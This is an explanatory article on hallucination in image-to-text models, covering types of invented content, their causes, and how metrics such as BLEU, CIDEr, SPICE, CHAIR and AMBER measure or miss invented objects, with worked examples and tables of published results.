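# Hallucinated content in image-conditioned text generation: how it is measured and whether metric-based training penalties reduce it

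## Invented content and how image-to-text models are trained

A vision-language model takes an image, usually with a text prompt, and generates text. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about documents and draft reports on medical scans. The text reads fluently even when it is wrong, and it sometimes states things the image does not support, which researchers call hallucination. In many attempts to reduce hallucination, developers score text with an automatic metric and train the model to improve that score.

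*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a photograph of a woman on a mobile phone. The captioning model Neural Baby Talk described it as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench," but the photograph contains no bench. Another model, TopDown, mentioned only the woman and the phone, and its caption was correct. Under the annotation rules of *HalLoc* (2025), a dataset for locating hallucinations word by word, an annotator would mark only "bench" as an invented object. The woman's relation to the bench would not count as a second error, because a relation error requires two objects that exist.

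### Kinds of invented content

*Hal-Eval* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) defines four types of hallucination. Object hallucination is the naming of an object that is not in the image, either by mislabelling a real one (a stool becomes a bench) or by adding one with no counterpart. Attribute hallucination is an error in a property of a real object, such as its colour, size or position. Relation hallucination is an error in how objects in the image relate to each other, as when a caption puts a person on a bicycle that she is standing next to. Event hallucination is the invention of both an object and a small story around it, as in the paper's example of a description of zebras that adds a kangaroo hopping nearby, "seemingly foraging".

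The event category is the least settled of these. In *OmniHallu*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) count a fabricated action or a wrong order of events as event hallucination, even if every object mentioned is in the image. *HalLoc* has a "scene" type instead of an event type. Figures for event hallucination are therefore hard to compare across benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues introduced the category because invented stories made up a larger share of the errors in longer descriptions. They used GPT-4 to sort the errors by comparing each description with a reference description, so a real object missing from the reference could be counted as invented.

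Hallucinations can also be divided by whether the image contradicts them or simply can't confirm them. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a photograph of a chest of drawers. A caption that puts a mirror on top is an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the picture. A caption that mentions letters inside the drawers is an extrinsic hallucination, because it can't be checked against the picture, even if it is true. The definition that Yang and colleagues use covers both kinds, since it counts any claim that the input contradicts or fails to support.

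Omitting objects is a different failure from inventing them, although *Not Blind but Silenced* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists omission as a form of hallucination. The two should be kept separate because a model can reduce one by increasing the other. The caption "a woman", for example, contains no invented objects but gives the reader almost no information. Any fall in invented objects should therefore be reported with object recall, or coverage, which is the share of the objects in the image that the text mentions. Users differ on whether coverage or correctness matters more. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study in which some visually impaired people preferred captions that covered more and others preferred captions that were correct.

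### From pixels to a sentence

Most current models join a vision encoder to a language model through a small connecting network. The encoder cuts the image into square patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, 4,096 in all, then averages neighbouring patches to shrink the grid to 16 by 16. This leaves 256 visual tokens, each summarising an area of 56 by 56 pixels. The connecting network then puts these tokens into the numerical format the language model uses for words.

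The language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the visual tokens, the prompt and the text so far. According to the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), the model then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it and repeats. Suppose the model has already written that a woman is talking on a phone "while sitting on a". The next word is influenced both by the visual tokens and by the phrase itself, which very often ends in "bench" or "chair". The basic procedure has no step that checks the chosen word against the picture. If the model writes "bench", that word becomes part of the context for everything after it.

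### What the training loss rewards

Training starts from pairs of an image and a reference text, typically a human-written caption, recipe or report. Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, describe a common recipe with two stages. First, developers train only the connecting network, on captions, and leave the encoder and the language model unchanged. Then they fine-tune, which means that they continue training on a more specific dataset, here one of images with questions and answers, and this time the language model changes too. Both stages minimise the cross-entropy loss:

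$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(a_t \mid a_{<t}, Q, I)$$

Here *I* is the image, *Q* the question or prompt, *a<sub>t</sub>* the token at position *t* of a reference answer with *T* tokens, and *q* the probability that the model gives to that token given the earlier reference tokens. The loss for a token is 0.69 if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and 3.00 if the probability is 0.05. Minimising the loss raises the probability of each reference token.

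A model can achieve much of that improvement without using the image. For example, suppose that in a set of training captions, "sitting on a" is followed by "bench" 70% of the time and "chair" 30% of the time. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 20,000 words would have a loss of 9.9 at this position. Learning the two frequencies, without using the image, would lower the average loss to 0.61, so perfect use of the image could lower it by only another 0.61. A model that learns only these frequencies and always picks the most probable word will write "bench" even when the image shows a chair. This tendency to continue a text the way similar texts usually continue, regardless of the image, is called the language prior.

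If the references are accurate, cross-entropy loss is lowest for a model that describes every image correctly. But the loss is averaged over all words, and a great many of them do not depend on the image. Lee and Hwang measured this dependence in LLaVA-1.5, a much-studied open model, by computing the loss on each token with the real image and again with a blurred one. In their examples, the real image lowered the loss on "white" by 3.59, which makes the correct word about 36 times as probable, while the difference for "the" was 0.03. The standard loss weights both words equally. When Lee and Hwang computed the loss only on the examples and tokens where the image helped most, the model relied more on the image, despite training on far less text.

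The loss also applies only to the reference text, never to what the model itself writes. In training, the model predicts each token from correct earlier words, but in use it continues its own words, which may already be wrong. Ji and colleagues discuss this mismatch for machine translation, and it arises in any model trained this way.

Training can also encourage a model to invent content when a reference says more than its source supports, as Ji and colleagues note. For example, a caption that names the friend on the other end of the phone teaches the model to supply names. Models now write some of the references too. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes using another vision-language model to rewrite web captions in more detail, and any details that model invented could end up in the training text.

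### Evidence on the causes

Rohrbach and colleagues tested the language-prior explanation on captioning models of 2018, which were small recurrent networks trained on MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human captions and object labels. They compared the captioning models' errors with the output of two other models, one that predicted objects from the image alone and one that predicted the next word from the preceding words alone. In one example, a caption for a photo of a plate of broccoli mentioned a fork that wasn't there. "Fork" was the language-only model's top prediction for the next word, and it was not among the image-only model's predictions.

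They then removed components from TopDown one at a time, which gave five versions. Of the objects each model mentioned, the full model invented 7.5% (the CHAIR metric) and one of the reduced versions invented 18.2%. Errors agreed with the language-only model in the versions that invented more, and with the image-only model in those that invented less.

The specific mistakes fit this account. Dining tables were the most frequently invented object in all but one model, and words like "sitting" and "top" tended to come just before them. Invented objects also came late, on average at the sixth word of a nine-word caption. However, five versions of one architecture are weak evidence for a causal claim. English word order probably also explains part of the lateness, since captions tend to name the main subject first and the furniture last.

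Newer models write paragraphs, and errors are still more common later in the text. In captions by LLaVA-1.5, *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) found that 4.12% of the objects in the first claim were invented, compared with 17.92% from the fourth claim on. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, doubt that length itself is responsible. When they cropped the image to about a third of its area, or put two sentences of description into the prompt, invented objects appeared earlier in the answer. They think the model runs out of objects it can recognise while the text still requires more, so it adds plausible ones. They also worked with older open models.

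*Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of current models. It tested 24 models on 4,500 multiple-choice questions about unusual but possible scenes, first without the image and then with it. One picture shows a boy who has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114, and the question is what he wrote. GPT-5.5 repeated 26% of its wrong no-image answers after receiving the picture, Gemini 3 Flash repeated 29%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated 30%.

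GPT-5.5 answered 70% of the same questions correctly, so nearly nine in ten of its errors repeated the answer it had given without the image. Random errors would also have included the other wrong options, although those may have been less plausible to begin with. The paper's overall figures mostly fall with model size, from 52% at 2 billion parameters to 30% at 38 billion in the InternVL3.5 family, despite the abstract's claim that larger models do no better. The images were chosen to defy expectation, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary captions.

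Language priors explain errors about attributes less well. In *When Visual Signals Mislead*, Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026) asked three small open models 10,791 questions about properties that an object did not have, such as whether a denim jacket was leather. They recorded how far each model leaned towards "yes" with the real image and with a blank grey one. The lean on the blank image, which isolates the language prior, barely predicted the errors (correlations of 0.07 to 0.18), although some colour words with a stronger prior did produce more false answers. The lean on the real image predicted the errors very well, but this is nearly true by definition, since the model answers "yes" exactly when that lean is positive.

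Models also sometimes follow the image when they should rely on general knowledge. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) paired general-knowledge questions with pictures altered to contradict the correct answers. Five models that scored 86–96% without the conflict fell to between 18% and 56% because they reported what the picture showed. The language prior is thus a well-supported cause of invented objects, but it does not explain all of these models' failures.

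### Three ways to bring a metric into training

One way to try to reduce invented content is to add a quality metric to the standard loss. The simplest method is loss weighting, which multiplies the cross-entropy loss of an example or a token by a number derived from the metric. For example, a developer might score the model's caption with BLEU, which measures word overlap with the reference, and multiply the loss by 1 + (1 − BLEU). The multiplier is then 1.8 for a caption with a BLEU of 0.2 and 1 for a perfect score. The loss is still computed only on the words of the reference, so the weight changes how strongly training pushes the model towards those words but does not specifically penalize an invented word such as "bench".

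A metric can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes captions, the metric scores them, and training makes high-scoring captions more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Some of the models that Rohrbach and colleagues compared were trained this way, with CIDEr, another measure of similarity to reference captions, as the reward.

The metric can also be used to pick the better of two answers to the same image. Training on many such preference pairs shifts the model towards the preferred answers. Human annotators can pick the answers instead, but they cost more.

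When training uses a reward or preference pairs, the metric scores the caption with the invented bench, so training can directly make that caption less likely, but only if the bench lowers its score. A metric based on similarity to other captions may not penalize the bench, and one that counts wrong objects may reward a model for naming fewer objects. It is therefore unclear whether a better metric score means less invented content.

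## What BLEU, CIDEr and similar scores measure, and how weakly they track invented objects

Text-similarity metrics such as BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR, CIDEr, SPICE and BERTScore rate a generated text by how closely it matches one or more reference texts, and none of them uses the image. An invented object lowers the score only because the word for it does not match the references, and a true detail that the references leave out lowers it in the same way.

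BLEU, CIDEr and similar scores compare generated text with text written by people, and were not designed to catch false statements. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced the oldest of them in *BLEU* (2002) to evaluate machine translation, on the principle that a translation is better the closer it is to a professional one. In *CIDEr* (2014), Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh sought to measure how closely a caption resembles the way most people describe an image, rather than how much people like the caption. They expected this comparison to capture accuracy as well, without a separate check.

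### BLEU

BLEU counts n-grams, which are sequences of *n* consecutive words. It is based mainly on precision, the share of n-grams in the generated text that also occur in a reference. Repeating a common word can inflate plain precision. Papineni and colleagues give the example of a text that consists of "the" seven times, with "The cat is on the mat" as a reference. All seven words occur in the reference, so plain precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore caps ("clips") the count of each n-gram at the largest number of times it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in this reference, so the clipped precision is 2/7.

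A very short text could still have perfect precision, so BLEU also includes a brevity penalty, BP. If *c* is the length of the generated text and *r* the length of the reference closest to it in length, then

$$\text{BLEU-}N = \mathrm{BP}\cdot\exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_n\right),\qquad \mathrm{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c\le r\end{cases}$$

where *p<sub>n</sub>* is the clipped precision for n-grams of length *n*. The usual version, BLEU-4, goes up to sequences of four words, and BLEU-2 stops at pairs. The formula takes a geometric mean, so a precision of zero at any length makes the whole score zero.

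Suppose a photograph shows a man surfing alone, and the only reference caption is "a man riding a wave on a surfboard". A model generates "a man riding a wave on a surfboard with a dog". Eight of its 11 words count as matches. "With" and "dog" are not in the reference, and BLEU clips the count of "a" from four to three, the number in the reference. Seven of the ten word pairs also match. The caption is longer than the reference, so there is no brevity penalty, and BLEU-2 is the square root of 8/11 × 7/10, or 0.71.

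Another model writes "a surfer carves through the surf", which is true. This caption shares only the word "a" with the reference, and no two-word sequence, so its BLEU-2 is 0.

A true caption that omits the surfboard can get a lower BLEU score than the one with the dog. Every word and word pair in "a man riding a wave" matches the reference, but the caption has five words and the reference has eight, so the brevity penalty reduces its score to 0.55.

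### CIDEr

In BLEU, a match on "a" counts for as much as a match on "surfboard". CIDEr gives more weight to n-grams that are rare in the reference captions of the whole dataset, because these usually say more about a particular image. The weighting scheme is TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". The weight of n-gram *k* in a sentence is

$$g_k = \frac{h_k}{\sum_l h_l}\,\log\frac{|I|}{d_k}$$

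Here *h<sub>k</sub>* is the number of times the n-gram occurs in the sentence, |*I*| is the number of images in the dataset, and *d<sub>k</sub>* is the number of images with at least one reference that contains the n-gram. An n-gram that occurs in the references for every image has a weight of zero, since the logarithm of 1 is 0.

Each sentence then becomes a list of weights, or vector. CIDEr compares the vector of the caption *c* with that of each of the *m* references *s<sub>j</sub>* by cosine similarity, and averages the results:

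$$\text{CIDEr}_n = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors have the same proportions and 0 if the sentences share no weighted n-gram. The final score is the average of CIDEr<sub>*n*</sub> for n-grams of one to four words.

For the surfing captions, suppose that the references contain "a" for every image, "on" and "with" for half of the images, "man" for one in five, "riding" and "dog" for one in 20, and "wave" and "surfboard" for one in 100. With natural logarithms, the rarity factor is 4.61 for "surfboard", 3.00 for "dog" and 0.69 for "on". Counting single words only, the caption with the dog scores 0.92 and "a man riding a wave" scores 0.78. The caption about the surfer scores 0, because the only word it shares with the reference is "a", which now has no weight. The weighting does not change the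 order of the three captions.

The penalty for an invented object does depend on how unusual the object is. If the model had added a parrot instead of a dog, and parrots occurred in the references for one image in 1,000, the score would be 0.73 instead of 0.92. BLEU-2 would be 0.71 in both cases. Penalizing rare objects more helps with unusual errors, but models mostly invent ordinary objects such as dining tables, whose names have low weights.

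Vedantam and colleagues were aware that developers might tune models to the score and get high numbers for poor captions. They therefore proposed a variant, CIDEr-D, which most later papers use under the name CIDEr. It clips repeated n-grams, as BLEU does, and no longer treats different forms of a word as the same. It also multiplies each comparison by a penalty for any difference in length between the caption and the reference:

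$$e^{-(l(c)-l(s_j))^2/2\sigma^2},\qquad \sigma=6$$

A length difference of three words, as in the first two surfing captions, reduces the score by 12%, and a difference of ten words reduces it by 75%. CIDEr-D also multiplies the score by 10, so a caption identical to all its references would score 10. Many papers multiply this by another 100, so published scores for short captions are often above 100.

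### ROUGE-L, METEOR, SPICE and BERTScore

ROUGE-L, a score from research on summarisation, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in the caption and the reference, with gaps allowed. It combines precision (the length of that sequence divided by the length of the caption) with recall (its length divided by the length of the reference). The caption with the dog contains the entire reference in order, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 8/11. The table gives the scores for all three captions, with precision and recall weighted equally.

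| Caption | Invents an object | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L | CIDEr (single words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a man riding a wave on a surfboard with a dog | yes | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| a man riding a wave | no | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| a surfer carves through the surf | no | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |

METEOR matches individual words, including words with the same stem or a similar meaning. It lowers the score if the matches are scattered instead of consecutive, and it weights recall more heavily than precision. Extra words, including words for objects that are not in the image, therefore reduce the score relatively little.

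SPICE converts each caption into a graph of objects, attributes and relations and compares the graphs, so phrasing matters less. In the surfing example, the reference contains roughly five such items: a man, a wave, a surfboard and two relations between them. The dog adds an object and a relation, neither of which has a match, so precision falls to 5/7. With perfect recall, the combined score is still 0.83.

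BERTScore uses BERT, a language model, to convert words into numerical vectors, then compares the vectors instead of the words. "Surfer" can then receive partial credit for its similarity to "man" or "surfboard" in a reference caption. This reduces the penalty for true captions that are worded differently from the references, but BERTScore still depends on those references and doesn't use the image.

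### Tests on the captioning models of 2018

In an example from Rohrbach and colleagues, one caption for a photograph of a woman on the phone mentions a bench that isn't there. It scored higher than the correct caption on CIDEr (0.87 against 0.54) and SPICE (0.22 against 0.13), but slightly lower on METEOR (0.23 against 0.26). The false caption was longer and said that the woman was sitting, so it had more opportunities to match the references. *Induced Numerical Instability* (2026) describes more generally how a caption can have the wrong meaning but still get a high CIDEr-D score because it keeps many phrases that are frequent in the references.

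To study how invented objects affect scores, Rohrbach and colleagues modified the TopDown model so that it could almost never name an object absent from the image. Both versions always chose the most probable word available, so their captions were identical up to the first invented object. For one image, the original model wrote "A cat is sitting on a bed in a room", although there was no cat. The restricted model wrote "A bed with a blanket and a pillow on it." This accurate caption scored lower than the original on CIDEr (0.53 versus 0.70) but higher on SPICE (0.24 versus 0.12).

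In another example, the original model mistook an animal for a cat and correctly mentioned a frisbee. The restricted model wrote "a black and white animal" and left out the frisbee. CIDEr fell from 0.37 to 0.17, which is partly justified because the new caption omits a real object. These two examples were selected, so they show that a truer caption can score lower but not how often it does. They also don't isolate the effect of a single word, because the rest of the sentence often changes too. After an invented object, the original model's next words differed from the restricted model's 47% of the time.

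The correlations cover many more captions. For three models, Rohrbach and colleagues correlated each caption's score with whether the caption was free of invented objects. They judged this with CHAIR, which checks the objects a caption mentions against those known to be in the image. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean none.

| Model | CIDEr | METEOR | SPICE |
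|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Att2In | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| TopDown | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

These correlations are low, but they slightly understate the relationship. A caption either contains an invented object or doesn't, and most don't. If about 15% do, as with FC, and the scores follow a bell curve, even a score that separated the two groups perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.65. At TopDown's rate of about 8%, the maximum is about 0.56. So the correlation probably falls from FC to TopDown partly because TopDown, the better model, invents objects less often.

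Under the same assumptions, these correlations imply that a randomly chosen caption without an invented object would have a higher CIDEr score than a randomly chosen caption with one about 70% of the time. With SPICE and the FC model, the figure is about 75%, compared with 50% by chance. The scores therefore contain some information about invented objects, but far too little to determine whether an individual caption has one.

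The correlations can't show that inventions *cause* the lower scores. They compare captions for different images, and a cluttered or unusual photograph may make a model both invent things and use wording that differs from the references. They also don't predict what happens when a developer trains a model to raise the score, since training can raise it in ways that were rare in the original captions.

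Models with similar scores can also invent objects at different rates. Rohrbach and colleagues grouped captions by SPICE score and found that, among captions with similar scores, those from the FC model were more likely to contain an invented object than those from TopDown. The gap was generally larger at low scores.

The same researchers tested whether people's ratings reflect something the scores don't measure. Crowd workers rated captions from five models for 500 images on a scale from 1 to 5, with three people rating each caption. For each image, the researchers calculated the correlation between ratings and scores across the five captions, then averaged over the images. They repeated this after adding 1 minus CHAIR to each score.

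| Score | Alone | With share of invented objects | With presence of any invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.269 | 0.304 | 0.299 |
| CIDEr | 0.282 | 0.322 | 0.321 |
| SPICE | 0.248 | 0.281 | 0.277 |

Agreement rose for all three scores, which suggests that raters cared about invented objects and that the scores did not fully account for them. But the gains were only 0.03 to 0.04, and agreement remained low. Adding the two numbers is a crude way to combine them, so a better method might have raised agreement more.

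### Long captions

Those tests used short captions. CIDEr stops working almost entirely on the paragraphs that newer models write. In *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025) gave several models the same MSCOCO photographs with two different prompts. When they asked LLaVA-1.5 for a brief description, it wrote 14.5 words on average and scored 69.6 on CIDEr (multiplied by 100). With its default prompt, it wrote 49.5 words and scored 0.3. InstructBLIP, another open model, fell from 142.2 to 2.8.

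The longer descriptions are very unlikely to have been over 50 times worse, and the length penalty alone would explain most of the drop in score. Human captions in this dataset have about ten words. CIDEr-D's penalty multiplies the score of a caption 40 words longer than its reference by less than a billionth. Removing every invented object from such a caption would still leave its score at practically zero.

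Longer references do not solve the problem. *The Devil is in the EOS* (Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva, 2025) evaluated captioning models on three datasets with detailed human or machine-edited descriptions, averaging 26, 45 and 136 words. On DOCCI, the dataset with the longest references, all three base models scored 0.00, and TinyLLaVA, a small model trained to write detailed captions, scored 2.23. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva attribute the low scores to the growing number of n-grams that can fail to match. The length penalty probably also lowers scores more on DOCCI, since even TinyLLaVA's captions were on average 75 words shorter than the references.

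The ranking of the models was also doubtful on the dataset with 26-word references. A version of BLIP-2 that wrote about ten words per image scored 21.9, while TinyLLaVA, which wrote 71, scored 3.6. On CAPTURE, a newer metric that compares the objects, attributes and relations in the caption and the reference, TinyLLaVA scored 54.4 and BLIP-2 scored 38.9.

In *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) compared the scores with human preferences. They collected more than 6,000 human judgments on pairs of detailed captions written by 14 models and by people. The annotators considered precision and informativeness, and strictly penalized hallucinations. The researchers then checked how often each metric's result for a pair matched the annotators' judgment (one caption better, the other better, or a tie), and how well the metric's ranking of the models matched the human ranking.

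| Metric | Agreement on individual pairs | Correlation with human ranking of models |
|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 0.384 | −0.279 |
| SPICE | 0.417 | 0.275 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.474 | 0.424 |
| METEOR | 0.576 | 0.785 |
| Length of the caption | 0.585 | 0.710 |

Two human annotators agreed on 68% of pairs, and random guessing would agree on at least a third, so CIDEr was close to useless for this purpose. Its ranking of the models even tended to be the reverse of the annotators' ranking. METEOR did much better, but choosing the longer caption matched the annotators slightly more often on individual pairs. METEOR may also have favored longer captions, because it emphasizes recall and a longer caption has more chances to include what the reference mentions. The annotators judged overall quality, so these results don't show how much of the disagreement concerned invented objects.

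High scores on short captions can also mislead. Sarto and colleagues scored one human caption per image against the other human captions for that image, and the average CIDEr score was 87.6. Show and Tell, a captioning model from 2015, scored 97.2, and BLIP-2 scored 146.0. CIDEr roughly measures how closely a caption follows the dataset's typical phrasing, and the models had learned to follow it more closely than any one person does.

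### The case for these scores

Text-similarity metrics can penalise wrong words, and the FOIL benchmark tests whether they do. It pairs correct captions from MSCOCO with copies in which a single word is replaced by a similar but false one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". A metric passes if it gives the correct caption the higher score. *DENEB* (Matsuda, Wada and Sugiura, 2024) reports how often this happened with one reference caption and with four.

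| Metric | One reference | Four references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 66.5% | 82.6% |
| ROUGE | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| SPICE | 75.5% | 86.1% |
| METEOR | 78.8% | 82.6% |
| CIDEr | 82.5% | 90.6% |
| BERTScore | 88.6% | 92.1% |

With four references, CIDEr did better than CLIP-S (87.2%), which compares the caption with the image. The figures depend on the set-up, and Sarto and colleagues give only 54.6% for ROUGE and 70.1% for METEOR. Still, the test is good evidence that a false word usually lowers the score if everything else stays the same.

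In practice, two models describe an image in different words and at different lengths, and these differences can easily outweigh the penalty for one false object. In the surfing example, the dog lowers BLEU-2 from 1 to 0.71, but the true caption about the surfer still scores 0. FOIL removes the variation in wording that makes the scores unreliable, so its results don't contradict the low correlations of 2018.

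More references reduce this problem, as the table shows, because there is a greater chance that one of them uses the same words as the model or mentions the same detail. If a second person had described the surfing photograph as "a surfer rides through the surf", BLEU-2 for "a surfer carves through the surf" would rise from 0 to 0.71. But the caption with the dog would still score 0.71, so the second reference would only produce a tie.

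The benefit of adding references also varies by metric. In a pilot study, Vedantam and colleagues measured how often metrics agreed with people about which of two sentences was more similar to human descriptions. For a version of ROUGE based on single words, agreement rose from 63% with one reference to 77% with five. For single-word BLEU, agreement fell as they added references, because a caption became more likely to match a poor reference. METEOR uses only the best-matching reference, which limits the benefit of the others. Detailed references are also expensive to write, and DOCCI, with its 136-word descriptions, has just one per image.

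Another defence is that these scores are meant for comparing systems, not individual texts. Papineni and colleagues wrote that BLEU needs to match human judgment only on average over a test set, where chance differences in wording should cancel out. Results from Rohrbach and colleagues partly support this. Among six captioning models trained with the standard cross-entropy loss, those with higher CIDEr scores generally invented objects less often. The model with the lowest CIDEr score, 90.8, invented objects in 17.7% of its captions, while the model with the highest, 113.7, did so in 8.3%. The main exception was Neural Baby Talk, which invented objects least often, in 7.4% of its captions, but had only the third-highest CIDEr score, 105.1.

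This pattern probably arose because models that recognised more of the image both matched the references better and invented fewer objects. The relationship may not hold when a change in training affects wording more than recognition. Rohrbach and colleagues also examined a model trained to write captions that a second network could not distinguish from human ones. Its CIDEr score was 79.3, compared with 100.4 for the same model trained with the standard loss, but 8.2% of its captions contained an invented object, compared with 10.7%.

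## Metrics that count invented objects and claims

Unlike text-similarity metrics, some metrics detect invented objects directly by comparing what a text mentions with a record of what the image shows. Rohrbach and colleagues introduced the oldest of these, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), in 2018, and it is still one of the most common.

### How CHAIR works

CHAIR covers 80 object categories that annotators labelled in MSCOCO, such as person, bench and dog. A program splits the caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and uses a list of synonyms to assign words to categories, so "player" becomes "person". It handles two-word names separately, so a hot dog doesn't count as a dog. The program ignores words that belong to no category, such as "wave".

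The program then checks each object against a list of the objects in the image. The list combines the annotators' labels with the objects named in the human reference captions, because each source has gaps. Annotators labelled dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables. People who write captions leave out much of what they see. When Rohrbach and colleagues used only one of the two sources, the measured rates rose because some correctly named objects counted as invented.

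CHAIR has two versions, one for objects and one for captions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Suppose a model writes these captions for three photographs:

| Caption | Objects counted | Not in the image |
|---|---|---|
| A woman with a handbag talks on a phone on a bench | 4 (person, handbag, cell phone, bench) | 1 (bench) |
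| A man riding a wave on a surfboard | 2 (person, surfboard) | 0 |
| A cat sleeps on a couch next to a laptop and a cup | 4 (cat, couch, laptop, cup) | 2 (laptop, cup) |

The captions mention ten objects, of which three are absent from the images, so CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is 0.30. Two of the three captions contain at least one invented object, so CHAIR<sub>s</sub> is 0.67. If the laptop were the only invented object in the cat caption, CHAIR<sub>s</sub> would still be 0.67.

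CHAIR needs no second AI model, so it takes little compute and anyone can repeat the calculation. But it matches single words and ignores their context. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a caption that calls an empty park a great place for people to enjoy the afternoon. CHAIR counts "people" as an invented object. It also counts a cat if the caption quotes the word "cat" from a shirt. The researchers left "orange" out of all their analyses because it caused so many problems as both a fruit and a colour.

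CHAIR also misses many real errors. If a caption describes two people when the image shows one, CHAIR finds no error because the category "person" is still correct. *MOCHa* (Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues, 2023) describes a caption that wrongly mentions a guitar and calls a child a man. CHAIR misses both errors because guitars are not among its 80 categories and "man" and "child" are both listed as synonyms of "person". It doesn't count wrong colours or wrong relations between objects either.

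### Length, prompts and decoding

A model's CHAIR score depends heavily on caption length. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models from 2023 with two prompts for short captions and two for long ones.

| Prompt | InstructBLIP CHAIR<sub>i</sub> | InstructBLIP CHAIR<sub>s</sub> | mPLUG-Owl CHAIR<sub>i</sub> | mPLUG-Owl CHAIR<sub>s</sub> |
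|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate a short caption of the image | 2.4% | 3.1% | 22.8% | 60.6% |
| Create a textual summary for the image | 5.0% | 6.5% | 23.0% | 61.3% |
| Provide a detailed description of the image | 27.0% | 60.9% | 26.0% | 71.4% |
| Create a detailed textual summary for the image | 25.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% | 66.3% |

On the short prompts, mPLUG-Owl's CHAIR<sub>s</sub> is 9 to 19 times InstructBLIP's, but on the long prompts it is less than 1.2 times as high. The main reason is probably that mPLUG-Owl writes much longer captions than InstructBLIP when asked for short ones. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) reports that captions written for the first of these prompts averaged 8.5 words from InstructBLIP and 36 from mPLUG-Owl. It also reports a CHAIR<sub>s</sub> of only 25.4% for mPLUG-Owl, against 60.6% in the later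 study, so figures from different papers may not be comparable even if the model and the prompt have the same names.

CHAIR<sub>s</sub> rises with caption length partly because a longer caption has more chances to include an invented object. If every object a model mentions has an independent 5% chance of being invented, a caption with two objects has about a 10% chance of containing an invention, and a caption with ten has about a 40% chance. That can't explain the change in CHAIR<sub>i</sub>, which is the share of mentioned objects that are invented. When InstructBLIP wrote more, its CHAIR<sub>i</sub> rose from between 2% and 5% to about 26%, so each object it mentioned was much more likely to be invented.

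Smaller changes in wording also affect the score. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for a short description in four different ways, CHAIR<sub>i</sub> ranged from 10.5% to 18.8%.

The decoding method, the rule for choosing each next word, also affects the score. Rohrbach and colleagues used beam search, which develops several candidate captions in parallel and keeps the most probable. Five candidates gave the lowest CHAIR scores for their models trained with cross-entropy loss, but one model trained to raise CIDEr had a CHAIR<sub>s</sub> of 12.2% with five candidates and 10.8% with one.

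Newer decoding methods can have larger effects. In *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) adjusted LLaVA-1.5's internal states while it wrote, and CHAIR<sub>s</sub> fell from 47.6% to 28.2%. The descriptions became about a tenth shorter, and object recall fell from 80.6% to 72.0%. They point out that the number of invented objects per token also fell, so shorter text is not the whole explanation. But naming fewer objects in each sentence would also lower that number, and the lower recall suggests that this contributed to the drop.

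The same study reports a CHAIR<sub>s</sub> of 6.8% for Qwen-VL-Chat without any special decoding. Its captions were less than a fifth as long as LLaVA-1.5's and mentioned 53.4% of the objects, so the low score is weak evidence that it recognizes objects more accurately than LLaVA-1.5.

### Reporting coverage with errors

*Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) pairs each error score with a measure of how informative the same response is, to tell whether a method makes a model more accurate or merely more cautious. One of the benchmarks it uses, AMBER, was designed for this. For *AMBER*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 1,004 images and listed all visible objects in each, including background such as the floor. Together, the lists cover 337 kinds of object, over four times as many as CHAIR's list.

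AMBER prompts the model with "Describe this image." and measures the share of mentioned objects that are invented, the share of responses with at least one invented object ("Hal"), and the share of annotated objects that the response mentions ("Cover"). It also measures the share of mentioned objects that annotators had listed as things they expected models to imagine in that image ("Cog"). AMBER calculates the share of invented objects for each response and averages the results, so the three captions above would score 0.25 instead of 0.30.

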